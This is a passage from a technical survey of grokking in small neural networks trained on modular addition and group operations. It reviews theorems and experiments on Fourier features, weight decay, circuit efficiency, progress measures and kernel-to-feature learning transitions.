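The 70 percent test accuracy at the end of memorization comes from symmetry, not real generalization. The network gives the same output for (a, b) and (b, a), so it also gets any test pair right if the mirror image is in the training data. With a random split, that should be about 72 percent of the test pairs. The network failed completely on the rest.

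The network memorized the training pairs in two stages. By about step 1,000, it had learned the pairs whose mirror image was also in the training data, while its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. It then learned these remaining pairs.

At the end of memorization, most neurons already had a leading frequency, with noise at the others. He et al. describe this as a disturbed version of the competition between frequencies on the full table. In the middle stage, the leading frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the rest, and the test loss fell sharply. After that, the loss was so small that weight decay was almost the only force left, and the final cleanup took a long time.

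The description fits the curves and explains why waves are visible well before the network generalizes. But it can't be a complete theory of grokking, because Power et al. and Gromov both saw networks generalize without weight decay.

Wang and colleagues describe a more specific role for weight decay. When the three Fourier coefficients of a frequency (one for each weight list) are aligned and have the same size s, their equations reduce to ds/dt = Cs² − λs, where λ is the strength of the weight decay and C is a constant. A frequency grows only if it starts above λ/C, and shrinks toward zero if it starts below. If every frequency in a neuron starts below this threshold, the whole neuron shrinks toward zero.

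They trained networks on 80 percent of the table, with random labels on a tenth of the training pairs:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | fits all training pairs, including the wrong labels, with test accuracy of 0 |
| 0.0001 | fits nearly all training pairs and generalizes |
| 0.0005 | generalizes and ignores the wrong labels |
| 0.001 | fails to learn |

Most neurons shrank toward zero, and those that grew had a clear dominant frequency. A threshold would produce this pattern, although the theory describes only the start of training and the networks used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

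### The theorem for all finite groups

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by the same research group as the analysis of modular addition, extends the early-training argument to every finite group. The network has quadratic neurons with separate weights for the two inputs and trains on the full multiplication table. Each neuron consists of three weight vectors of norm 1 and a separate scale. Training first changes only the vectors, with the scales fixed at a small value, and then only the scales.

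The theorem concerns the changes to the lists. With probability 1 over the random starting weights, every neuron converges to a single non-trivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is a different irrep). The neuron's three Fourier coefficients for this irrep are rank-one matrices, and each is a positive multiple of the product of the other two, in a suitable order. The best quadratic neurons in the margin theorem for groups have this same form, with three shared vectors.

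The proof treats training as climbing an energy, which for each neuron is

sum over non-trivial irreps of d · trace(W\* V U)

where U, V and W are the coefficient matrices of the three lists and the star denotes the conjugate transpose. This is once more the average margin with equal class weights, up to a constant factor. The climb has to end at a stationary point, and the proof rules out all but one kind:

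- Points with negative energy, and those that contain only the trivial irrep, are reachable only if the three lists start with exactly equal amounts of every irrep. A random start has probability zero of satisfying this.
- At the other points with zero energy, and at points that mix irreps or have coefficients of higher rank, there is always a direction in which the energy rises. Random starting weights avoid such points with probability 1.
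- This leaves the points with positive energy, one irrep and rank-one coefficients.

These remaining points aren't all equally high. In S5, sign neurons reach the highest energy, so a method that took every neuron to the global maximum at this stage would produce a network that could only tell even permutations from odd ones. The trained network avoids this because its neurons settle on lower peaks, and the random starting weights make them more likely to reach the larger irreps, even though those have lower energy.

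For addition modulo an odd prime, all frequencies reach the same energy. Random starting lists make every frequency equally likely to dominate and make the two input phases independent and uniform. Because the neurons also have equal norms, the unwanted terms, including those that cause the false peaks, average out as the width grows, and the normalized L2,3 margin approaches the maximum. Training therefore reaches the predicted weights in this idealized setting, even though it only increases the average margin. For S5, the neurons' cubed norms would have to be divided among the irreps in proportion to d^2.5, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

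Several conditions limit the result:

- The theorem uses the approximate loss for small logits. The paper bounds the difference from the true loss over any fixed time, and the bound grows with time. A small enough scale thus gives neurons of any desired purity, but there is no guarantee for training that continues indefinitely.
- Fixing the lengths of the lists prevents well-aligned neurons from outgrowing the rest. Ordinary training has no such constraint.
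- The proof that the finished network answers every input correctly covers only very wide networks with shared input weights, on commutative groups in which no non-trivial irrep equals its own conjugate. Cyclic groups of odd order qualify.
- In the analysis of the scales, all neurons share one scale, so the network can't rebalance its irreps. If the network is already correct, the scale grows at least logarithmically with time and the loss falls to zero.

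In an experiment on a non-commutative group of 21 elements, the network also reached full accuracy, and its coefficients became aligned and rank one. Giving each neuron its own scale worked just as well. These results are all for training on the full table, and the paper leaves training on part of the table as an open problem.

### Other accounts of the training process

*Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) uses a modified squared error instead of cross-entropy. As He and colleagues explain, this loss splits into one part per frequency. Each part depends only on sums, over neurons, of products of three Fourier coefficients. A heuristic argument shows that, in the limit of infinite width, the sums with three matching frequencies go to 1 and the mixed ones go to 0. The argument assumes symmetric random starting weights and drops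 some terms of the loss. Single-frequency neurons with aligned phases give these limiting values, but so does the lookup table, because its mixed terms cancel between neurons. The sums alone therefore don't explain why each neuron becomes a pure wave. He and colleagues' equations explain this for small weights, because they follow each neuron separately.

Tian's *A Framework on Dynamics of Feature Emergence and Delayed Generalization* (2025) divides grokking into lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning, and derives scaling laws for when features emerge in group arithmetic. He et al. see a similarity to their own three stages, but the correspondence is loose. They define their stages by the balance between the loss and weight decay, whereas Tian's depend on whether neurons learn features and whether they interact.

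*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) starts from the interaction between neurons. It divides them into dormant neurons, whose weights are still tiny, and active neurons. The dormant neurons maximize a utility function until one of them becomes active, and then the active neurons minimize a cost function. *Sequential Group Composition* uses this method to derive that irreps appear one after another.

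In the theorem for all finite groups, by contrast, the neurons choose their irreps in parallel. The two accounts are compatible because they make different assumptions. The theorem assumes logits near zero, so no neuron has yet changed the errors that the others respond to. In the alternating account, each active group of neurons removes part of the error before the next group grows. Chughtai and colleagues' S5 networks learned the sign irrep long before the standard one, which looks more like the alternating account. But they used ReLU and weight decay and trained on only part of the multiplication table, so neither theory covers them.

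### A neuron that never becomes a wave

Memana shows that the early competition does not always leave a neuron trained on modular addition with a single frequency. The counterexample, which holds for any prime p of at least 5, is a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on the full table by gradient flow on cross-entropy without weight decay.

In the simplest version, the starting weights make the neuron active on only one entry of the table, 0 + 0. Its output weight for the correct answer, 0, is negative, and its other output weights are zero, so the neuron lowers the score of the correct answer when it is active. Training therefore reduces the input weights u_0 and v_0, and their sum reaches zero after a finite time. The neuron is then inactive on every input, so its gradient is zero and its weights stop changing.

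In each of the three frozen lists, all entries but one are equal. Such a list is a constant plus a spike, and a spike contains all frequencies equally. Every frequency therefore has exactly 2/(p − 1) of the neuron's Fourier energy, or 9 percent for p = 23. An open region of starting weights leads to frozen weights with more than one frequency, so this failure has positive probability under Gaussian initialization. Memana doesn't estimate that probability.

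An appendix, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted in conversation with Memana, covers the case where the neuron memorizes one entry. The neuron then stays active forever, and its weights grow without limit. Further versions cover ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps and smooth activations that are exactly zero for negative inputs. The cases of momentum, Adam, random minibatches and activations such as softplus, which is positive everywhere, remain open.

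The counterexample refutes the claim that gradient training on modular addition always aligns a single ReLU neuron with one frequency. It doesn't contradict Lyu and Li's theorem, because a single neuron can never fit the table and its loss stays positive. The margin theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes a far wider network, and the early analysis of He and colleagues doesn't apply because it relies on quadratic neurons.

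Small starting weights wouldn't prevent the failure, though. Memana's conditions concern only the proportions between the weights, so the example still works if all of them are scaled down. A ReLU neuron can fail this way because it can be inactive on most of the table and receive no gradient from those entries, whereas a quadratic neuron receives gradient from almost every entry. A proof for ReLU networks will therefore have to deal with neurons that stop firing or memorize single entries. In a wide network such neurons may do little harm, since the others can still supply every frequency. Chughtai and colleagues' S5 network worked even though two of its neurons never fired.

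## Weight norm and circuit efficiency as explanations of grokking

The theory of early training explains how single frequencies and irreps come to dominate neurons, but not why a network that already fits its training data takes so long to generalize. Two accounts attribute the delay to the size of the weights. In one, a network generalizes once its weight norm has shrunk to a suitable value. In the other, weight decay gradually replaces a memorizing circuit with a generalizing circuit that needs a smaller weight norm to produce the same logits.

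### Loss as a function of the norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark fix a weight norm, search for the lowest training loss that weights of this norm can reach, and record the test loss at the same weights. Repeating this for many norms gives two curves. The training loss curve is shaped like an L, falling from high values at small norms and then staying near zero. The test loss curve is shaped like a U, with its lowest values in a middle range of norms.

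A network that starts to the right of this range will grok. It quickly finds nearby weights that fit the training data, and then the gradient almost vanishes, so only weight decay still moves the network. If λ is the strength of the weight decay, the norm shrinks like exp(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Drifting from the initial norm N₀ down to a norm N_c where the test loss is low therefore takes

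t ≈ ln(N₀/N_c) / λ

Halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

This drift can't fully explain grokking on modular addition. The transformer in *Omnigrok* had a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so weight decay alone would shrink its norm by a factor of e every 1,000 steps. It copies the set-up of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which took around 10,000 steps to generalize. Over that time, weight decay alone would have shrunk the norm more than 20,000-fold.

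Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute the rest of the delay to the embeddings. If the embeddings are arranged randomly, the rest of the network has to learn roughly p² cases separately, while a good arrangement reduces this to roughly p and so requires a smaller weight norm. As weight decay shrinks a network with poor embeddings, the training loss starts to rise again, and its gradient pushes the embeddings toward a better arrangement. In a toy model of ordinary addition, the network spends part of the delay drifting to the edge of the low-loss region and the rest moving along that edge. The total time is still inversely proportional to the weight decay.

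### Inducing and removing the delay

The account predicts that larger initial weights cause grokking and smaller ones prevent it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark first tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. With initial weights at half the usual scale, the network generalized quickly regardless of weight decay. With initial weights at twice the usual scale, it never generalized without weight decay, generalized late with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a weight decay of 1. The network took the same time to fit the training data in all these cases.

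Larger initial weights also produced grokking on MNIST handwritten digits when the network trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this example. The network reached a final test accuracy of only about 80 percent. A linear classifier fitted to its last hidden layer at various times got worse before the network generalized, so training was damaging the features instead of slowly improving them. With normal initial weights and the full dataset, both the damage and the delay in generalization disappeared.

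The modular addition results are more convincing. For transformers with p = 113, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. The norm rose while the network memorized, then fell below its initial value as the network generalized. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark held the norm at 0.8 times its usual initial value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

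*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) also found that weight decay matters more than architecture, and that too little or too much prevents grokking. For addition modulo 97, four-layer GELU networks generalized in all five runs with a weight decay of 0.0005 and in none with 0.002. But the two sets of runs also differed in learning rate and width, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

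### Two circuits that compete for norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, ask why weight decay should favor generalization. They assume that the network contains two circuits that fit the training data, one that memorizes it and one that generalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits with the same weight norm. Cross-entropy rewards larger logits and weight decay penalizes norm, so training can lower the total loss by moving norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

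Grokking then requires three things:

- The generalizing circuit works on unseen pairs, and the memorizing circuit doesn't.
- The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training adjusts only the strength of each table. The memorizing table needed twice as much norm as the generalizing one to produce the same logits. The simulation showed grokking when all three ingredients were present. When the generalizing table needed more norm instead, the test loss stayed high, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, generalization was not delayed.

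The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient for grokking, but not that real networks have them. Varma and colleagues don't explain why generalizing circuits develop slowly. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, provide evidence that fast memorization matters. They replaced the one-hot inputs for modular addition with random binary codes of length 14, which make the pairs harder to memorize, and the delay before generalization disappeared.

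A memorizing circuit should also become less efficient as the training set grows, because it needs more norm to store each additional pair, while a generalizing circuit already handles the new pairs. Varma and colleagues confirmed this for one-layer transformers with p = 113. They trained memorizing networks on random labels and generalizing networks on large parts of the table, checking that waves supplied more than 95 percent of the generalizing networks' logit norm. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the size of the training set in the memorizing networks and stayed constant in the generalizing ones. However, efficiency varied widely across random seeds, and some of the memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

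### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If one circuit's efficiency falls with more data and the other's doesn't, the two should be equally efficient at some critical data size. Surprisingly, this implies that a network that has already generalized should stop generalizing if it continues training on a small enough part of its old data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

Varma et al. trained transformers on all 12,769 input pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, although the networks still got every training pair right. The drop was sharp and happened at the same subset size for every weight decay strength they tried. The theory predicts this because the strength of weight decay doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. They also saw this drop, which they call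 ungrokking, on other modular operations and on permutation groups.

Near the critical size, neither circuit has a clear advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and generalize only partly. To look for this semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, using 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training, including one with 83 percent test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. One network with 1,532 training pairs reached about 55 percent after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then its norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100 percent.

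Ungrokking is stronger evidence than semi-grokking, because the theory predicted ungrokking and its independence from weight decay but only allowed for semi-grokking. The results also show that there is no single critical size. Networks that had already generalized fell to about 70 percent accuracy when trained further on 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues concede that the critical size is an oversimplified concept.

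Some reported thresholds may reflect how long the researchers trained their networks. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) puts the critical size at about 25 percent of the table, based on runs of up to 30,000 steps. The network trained on 1,532 pairs, 12 percent of the table, still generalized, but it took 18 million epochs.

### Efficiency as normalized margin

Efficiency is closely related to the normalized margin. Varma and colleagues don't draw this link, so what follows is an inference from the definitions. In a homogeneous network, a normalized margin of γ becomes a margin of M = γN^ν at norm N. The norm needed for a margin of M is therefore

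N = (M/γ)^(1/ν)

For the quadratic network, ν is 3, so an eightfold increase in γ halves the norm. Varma and colleagues model a circuit's norm in nearly the same way. In their model, a circuit that needs norm P for logits of a standard size needs norm w^(1/κ) · P for logits w times as large. If κ = ν and we measure logit size by the margin, then γ equals 1/P^ν, and the more efficient circuit has the larger normalized margin.

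Varma and colleagues measure the logit of the correct answer, whereas the margin also depends on the wrong answer with the highest logit and on the example where the gap between the two is smallest. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out the wrong answers.

Their argument about dataset size is easy to prove in terms of the margin. A network's margin depends on its worst training pair, so adding a pair can never raise it. The largest normalized margin that any network can reach on the training data therefore cannot rise as the data grows. And a network with normalized margin γ on the full table has at least that margin on every subset of it.

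For the quadratic network, we can even calculate a critical size for one particular memorizing network. The rescaled lookup table described earlier, restricted to n training pairs, has a normalized L2,3 margin of 0.385/n. The network of waves has 0.272/(√p · (p − 1)) on any training set. The two are equal at n = √(2p) · (p − 1). For p = 113:

| Training pairs | Share of the table | Margin, lookup table | Margin, waves | Norm of the lookup table relative to waves, at equal margin |
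|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 3% | 0.00099 | 0.00023 | 0.61 |
| 1,684 | 13% | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 1.00 |
| 3,831 | 30% | 0.00010 | 0.00023 | 1.32 |
| 12,769 | 100% | 0.00003 | 0.00023 | 1.96 |

The crossover at 1,684 pairs falls in the range where Varma and colleagues found semi-grokking. This is probably a coincidence, since they trained transformers with ordinary weight decay, and a more efficient memorizing network might have a larger margin than the lookup table. But the calculation shows that the theorem's network of waves doesn't have the largest margin for every training set. With 390 pairs, the lookup table has more than four times the margin of the waves, yet it fails on every pair outside the training set. So the margin explains generalization only when the training set is large enough.

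Varma and colleagues also prove which division of a network's norm is optimal when several circuits give the same logits on the training data. If κ is at least 2, ordinary weight decay favors putting all the norm into the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, a mixture is best. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, for which a circuit that needs half the norm gets eight times the weight. But a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has κ = 2, and additional layers raise it. Semi-grokking is hard to reconcile with this simple model, since it needs a mixture, which is optimal only for κ below 2. A possible reason is that the model scales each circuit as a whole, whereas a real network can memorize some pairs and not others.

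### Holding the norm fixed

A falling norm that accompanies generalization could be a side effect. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the norm directly to test whether it matters in itself. They used AdamW to train a network with one hidden layer on 40 percent of the addition table for p = 59. Without this control, the network generalized when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. This value hardly changed with the learning rate or the amount of training data, but it did depend on the weight decay.

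In the main experiment, they waited until the network had memorized its training data and then rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen value. They repeated this with 16 random seeds per value:

| Norm | Relative to 54.6 | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

(In the last row, a few networks hadn't generalized when training stopped at 30,000 steps, so the true median may be slightly higher.)

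The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so they don't need to reach a particular norm first. But the norm strongly affects how long generalization takes. Up to 1.25 times the natural norm, the time grows exponentially, roughly doubling with every additional 10 percent. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterward, had little effect because training soon restored the usual norm.

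This is good evidence that the norm influences the timing, but it weakens the idea that generalization consists of a fall in norm. Weight decay has almost no effect when the norm is constant, because it shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and the rescaling immediately undoes this. The networks must therefore have generalized by changing the direction of their weights. At a fixed norm, the main way to lower a small cross-entropy loss further is to increase the normalized margin, so the result fits the margin account. However, Truong and colleagues didn't measure the margin, and their GELU network is only approximately homogeneous.

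The margin account also suggests why a high norm causes a delay. A memorizing network with a larger norm has less loss left, so it gains less from a better weight direction. This would make the steps of plain gradient descent much smaller, but AdamW rescales its steps, so the argument doesn't explain the exponential growth in these experiments. Truong and colleagues don't derive it either.

They argue that no weight decay setting can reproduce the delays at norms of 63 to 71, but this conflicts with their own data. Their comparison includes only strengths from 1 to 8, and they report elsewhere that networks with a strength of 0.3 generalize at a norm of about 63. If the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay, as in *Omnigrok*, lowering the strength from 1 to 0.3 should make the delay 3.3 times as long. The table shows the same ratio between the delays at norms of 62.8 and 54.6.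 So weak weight decay may be enough to produce the delay at 62.8.

The effect was about twice as steep in a one-layer attention model without layer normalization, which rescales a network's activations to a standard size. With layer normalization, fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the time by a factor of about two at most. This makes sense, because most of the weights can then grow without changing the output. In a matched comparison by Manir and Rupa, as Truong and colleagues summarize it, ReLU and GELU networks generalized at identical norms, but one kind took 6.9 times as long as the other. This shows that the norm can't be the only influence on timing, though the comparison used only one seed per network.

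### Generalization while the norm rises

Several studies report grokking without weight decay. According to Prieto and colleagues, Gromov found it in shallow networks trained with squared error and no regularization, and so did Kumar and colleagues, who explain grokking as a change from fixed to learned features. Prakash and Martin's *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) cites Golechha's *Progress measures for grokking on real-world tasks* (2024) for grokking while the weight norm rises, and reports the same on handwritten digits. He and colleagues' network generalized while its norm was still rising, even under strong weight decay.

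Singh and colleagues also conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking. Their evidence is weaker, because their networks learned partly from the outputs of another network that had already generalized on a different modulus. A network trained with neither these outputs nor weight decay did not generalize within 15,000 steps.

Prieto and colleagues provide the clearest case and explain why weight decay so often seems necessary. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 40 percent of the addition table for p = 113. Without weight decay, the networks stayed at chance on the test pairs because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct answer's logit exceeds every other by more than about 16, rounding removes the wrong answers from the sum that turns logits into probabilities. The loss is then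 exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer contributes to the gradient. When they replaced the exponential in this sum with a function that grows more slowly, a change they call StableMax, the networks generalized without weight decay while their norm increased substantially.

This rules out the claim that the norm N has to fall, but generalizing networks could still have a larger normalized margin γ, because the margin is γN^ν and γ and N can rise together. If the norm and γ both double, the margin of a quadratic network grows 16-fold. Lyu and Li's theorem describes this kind of training, in which the norm grows and the normalized margin essentially never falls. Varma and colleagues suggest that such an implicit bias favors the generalizing circuit when there is no weight decay, and they accept that their account is incomplete for that case.

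Another experiment by Prieto and colleagues supports this reply. After a network has fitted its training data, most of the gradient only scales up the logits, usually by making the weights larger in their current direction. When they removed this part of the gradient, the networks generalized with almost no delay. In a homogeneous network, only the remaining part can increase the normalized margin.

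But the reply doesn't cover the StableMax experiment, where the norm rose most clearly. Lyu and Li's theorem assumes a loss that falls exponentially as the margin grows. The StableMax loss falls much more slowly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the normalized margin rises. Measuring the normalized margin on the training pairs during such a run would show whether it does.

The reply fails for squared error, which has fixed targets, usually 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Once the network fits these targets well, the margin stays close to 1, so the normalized margin has to fall if the norm keeps rising. In a homogeneous network with ν = 3, a 26 percent increase in norm cuts it in half. Prakash and Martin's network for handwritten digits used squared error, so a growing normalized margin can't explain any improvement after the network had closely fitted its targets. The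 calculation is only approximate for this network because it also had biases. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and had dropped to about 50 percent by 10 million, while its training accuracy remained perfect. With a small weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dropped only slightly.

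## Progress measures and the change from kernel learning to feature learning

The weight norm is one number for the whole network, so it can't show which circuit is growing while test accuracy is flat. To track the circuit directly, Nanda and colleagues first identified the waves that their trained transformer used for addition modulo 113. They then went back through its training and measured how well it performed with only those waves, and how well without them.

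### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures start from the logits at a given point in training. For each answer, the logits form a 113 × 113 table over the inputs a and b, and a two-dimensional Fourier transform splits this table into products of waves.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the terms that make up cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)) at the finished network's five key frequencies. It is low if these waves are enough to find the right answers.
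- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can get these pairs right without the waves, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign of memorization.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
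| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The embedding and output weights also became concentrated on a few frequencies, mostly during cleanup. Chughtai and colleagues adapted the two measures to group multiplication and found the same phases, though the phases overlapped.

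So the network changes a great deal during the flat stretch. By the time the test loss drops, it has been shifting from memorization to waves for 8,000 steps. A simple model shows how test accuracy can hide this. Suppose that on an unseen pair the waves give the correct answer the same lead over all 112 wrong answers, and that the memorizing part of the network adds independent random noise to every logit. Accuracy then depends only on the lead divided by the standard deviation of the noise:

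| Lead divided by noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen pairs | 1% | 3% | 8% | 31% | 66% | 91% | 99% |

A circuit whose lead is half the size of the noise barely affects accuracy, even though it is already present in the network. Growing waves and shrinking noise both raise the ratio of lead to noise, so gradual changes inside the network can produce a fairly sudden rise in accuracy.

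Nobody can compute the measures until training is over, which is a serious limitation. They require the key frequencies, which are known only from the finished network. As a result, a wave that grows for a while but is later displaced by other frequencies counts as memorization, even if it helps on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to one task and can't predict when the test loss will drop.

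The measures also don't explain why the circuit grows. Nanda and colleagues suspect weight decay, because the weights shrink during circuit formation and their networks didn't generalize without some form of regularization. But two curves falling at the same time don't establish a cause. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, both to progress measures in general and to the formulas for maximum-margin weights. Their own explanation starts with how a network behaves when its features hardly change.

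### Learning with fixed features

In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output is nearly linear in the change:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) is a fixed list of features for the input x, and training only changes how much each feature contributes to the output. Training on one input changes the network's output on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, which is called the neural tangent kernel.

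For the quadratic network we can calculate the kernel. If all starting weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and normally distributed, the average contribution per neuron to the kernel for one answer's logit is:

| What the two input pairs share | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 4 |
| One input | 10 |
| Both inputs | 28 |

The kernel doesn't reflect addition. The pairs (3, 4) and (2, 5) have the same sum, but their kernel value is 4, the same as for any two pairs with no number in common.

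This makes the network less accurate than random guessing on unseen pairs. Its scores for an unseen pair (a, b) depend on the training pairs that share a or b, which are in the same row or column of the addition table. Each answer occurs only once in each row and column, so none of these training pairs has the same answer as (a, b). The correct answer therefore tends to score below average.

### How much data a fixed kernel needs

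*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of symmetry to prove a general lower bound. The theorem applies to every kernel method that treats the residues as interchangeable symbols, including the kernel regime of the quadratic network with random starting weights. If such a method is trained on fewer than C · p² pairs, where C is an unspecified constant, its expected squared error is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. To get below that error, it needs a fixed share of the table, however large p is.

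The proof relies on one-hot inputs carrying no information about order. If we rename the residues at random, training is the same except for the names. A method that learns the addition table from n pairs must therefore learn every renamed table equally well. A kernel method's features are fixed before training, and n examples confine its predictions to a space whose dimension grows only in proportion to n. When n is too small, most of the renamed tables are far from every function in this space.

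The same features are enough to memorize the training data. For a version of the task where the network takes a, b and c as input and classifies whether c is the sum, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that the kernel method can fit about p² training examples perfectly with only about p neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The kernel method therefore accounts for both the perfect training accuracy and the poor generalization in the early phase of grokking.

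They point out that a large squared error doesn't guarantee wrong answers, because the correct answer could still have the highest score. They leave a lower bound on the error rate as an open problem. The calculation above suggests that the quadratic network's average kernel does give wrong answers, but it doesn't prove this for networks of finite width.

A method that updates its kernel from the data can escape the bound. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that Mallinar and colleagues found grokking on modular arithmetic in recursive feature machines, which are kernel methods that repeatedly adjust their features to the training data. These methods also learn Fourier features, although they use neither a neural network nor gradient descent. This is good evidence that the fixed features are what prevent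 generalization.

For networks outside the kernel regime, Mohamadi and colleagues prove an upper bound. It applies to quadratic networks with at least 8p neurons, and at most some constant multiple of p, that get all n training pairs right. They measure the margin after rescaling the weights so that the largest has absolute value 1. If this margin is at least proportional to p, the error rate on the whole table is at most about

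√(p^(5/3) / n)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. About p^(5/3) training pairs are therefore enough, and the share of the table this represents shrinks as p grows. Making p eight times as large halves it. For p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,640 pairs, or 21 percent of the table, but the unknown constants rule out a direct comparison with measured thresholds.

This result covers unseen pairs, which the maximum-margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues can't address because it assumes training on the full table. A large margin on part of the table guarantees mostly correct answers on the rest. Mohamadi and colleagues build a network from waves to show that such a margin is possible, but the guarantee doesn't require the trained network to use waves. They remark that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's wave solution. They chose the largest weight as their norm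 because of its connection with AdamW. As calculated earlier, a limit on the largest weight doesn't favor pure cosines.

They don't prove that training reaches such a margin, but they trained networks by gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight, and these networks generalized from 2p^(5/3) pairs. The tangent kernel barely changed until the networks had fitted their training data, and then changed drastically. The same happened in a one-layer transformer. Smaller starting weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy but also slowed training, so the networks took longer to generalize.

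### From a fixed kernel to a larger margin

Lyu and colleagues give two possible explanations for why smooth homogeneous networks stay in the kernel regime for so long and then leave it: very large starting weights and a small weight decay λ. The starting weights are α times a fixed weight vector for which the network's output is zero.

At first, weight decay shrinks the weights without turning them much, so after time t they are about αe^(−λt) times the fixed list. Since the output grows with the power ν of the weights' size, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data while they are large. For ν = 3 and α = 100, the change in direction needed to move an output by about 1 is roughly:

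| λt | Size of the weights relative to the fixed list | Change in direction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.000001 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 4.6 | 1 | 1 |

The linear approximation holds only while the change in direction is small, so it fails at about t = ln(α)/λ. Lyu and colleagues prove that shortly before this time, the network gives the same answers as the linear classifier with the largest margin on the fixed features. Shortly after it, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem for the whole network, the same problem as in Lyu and Li's theorem. Both times are within any chosen percentage of ln(α)/λ if α is large enough, which makes the theorem one of the few results that explain why the change is sharp.

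The time ln(α)/λ is essentially the formula from *Omnigrok* for how long the norm takes to fall to a favorable range. But in Lyu and colleagues' theory, the norm matters because it determines whether the network can fit the data without learning new features. The norm can't by itself determine whether the network generalizes, since a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm.

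They tested the two influences on addition modulo 97, training a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on 40 percent of the addition table. The network fitted its training data within a million steps and generalized after roughly ten million. With their learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, weight decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of e every five million steps, so the delay is about as long as expected. Larger starting weights lengthened the delay, and stronger weight decay shortened it until the decay was so strong that training failed. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this network, since ReLU isn't smooth and the task has 97 possible answers.

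A network with a larger margin can be less accurate on unseen data. Lyu and colleagues also built a task on which the early phase, with its fixed features, generalizes better than the late phase. Their network first reached 100 percent accuracy on both training and test data, and much later its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50 percent, which is chance level for two possible answers. They call this misgrokking. Modular addition carries the same risk, because the lookup table from the previous section has a larger margin than the waves when the training set is small.

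Without weight decay, the margin can still grow, and Lyu and colleagues' network did eventually generalize. But its test accuracy rose as training time (the sum of the learning rates) went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. They could run this experiment only because they divided the learning rate by the loss. Slow margin growth under plain gradient descent therefore poorly explains why some networks generalize in ordinary training times without weight decay.

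### Controlling the delay through the output scale

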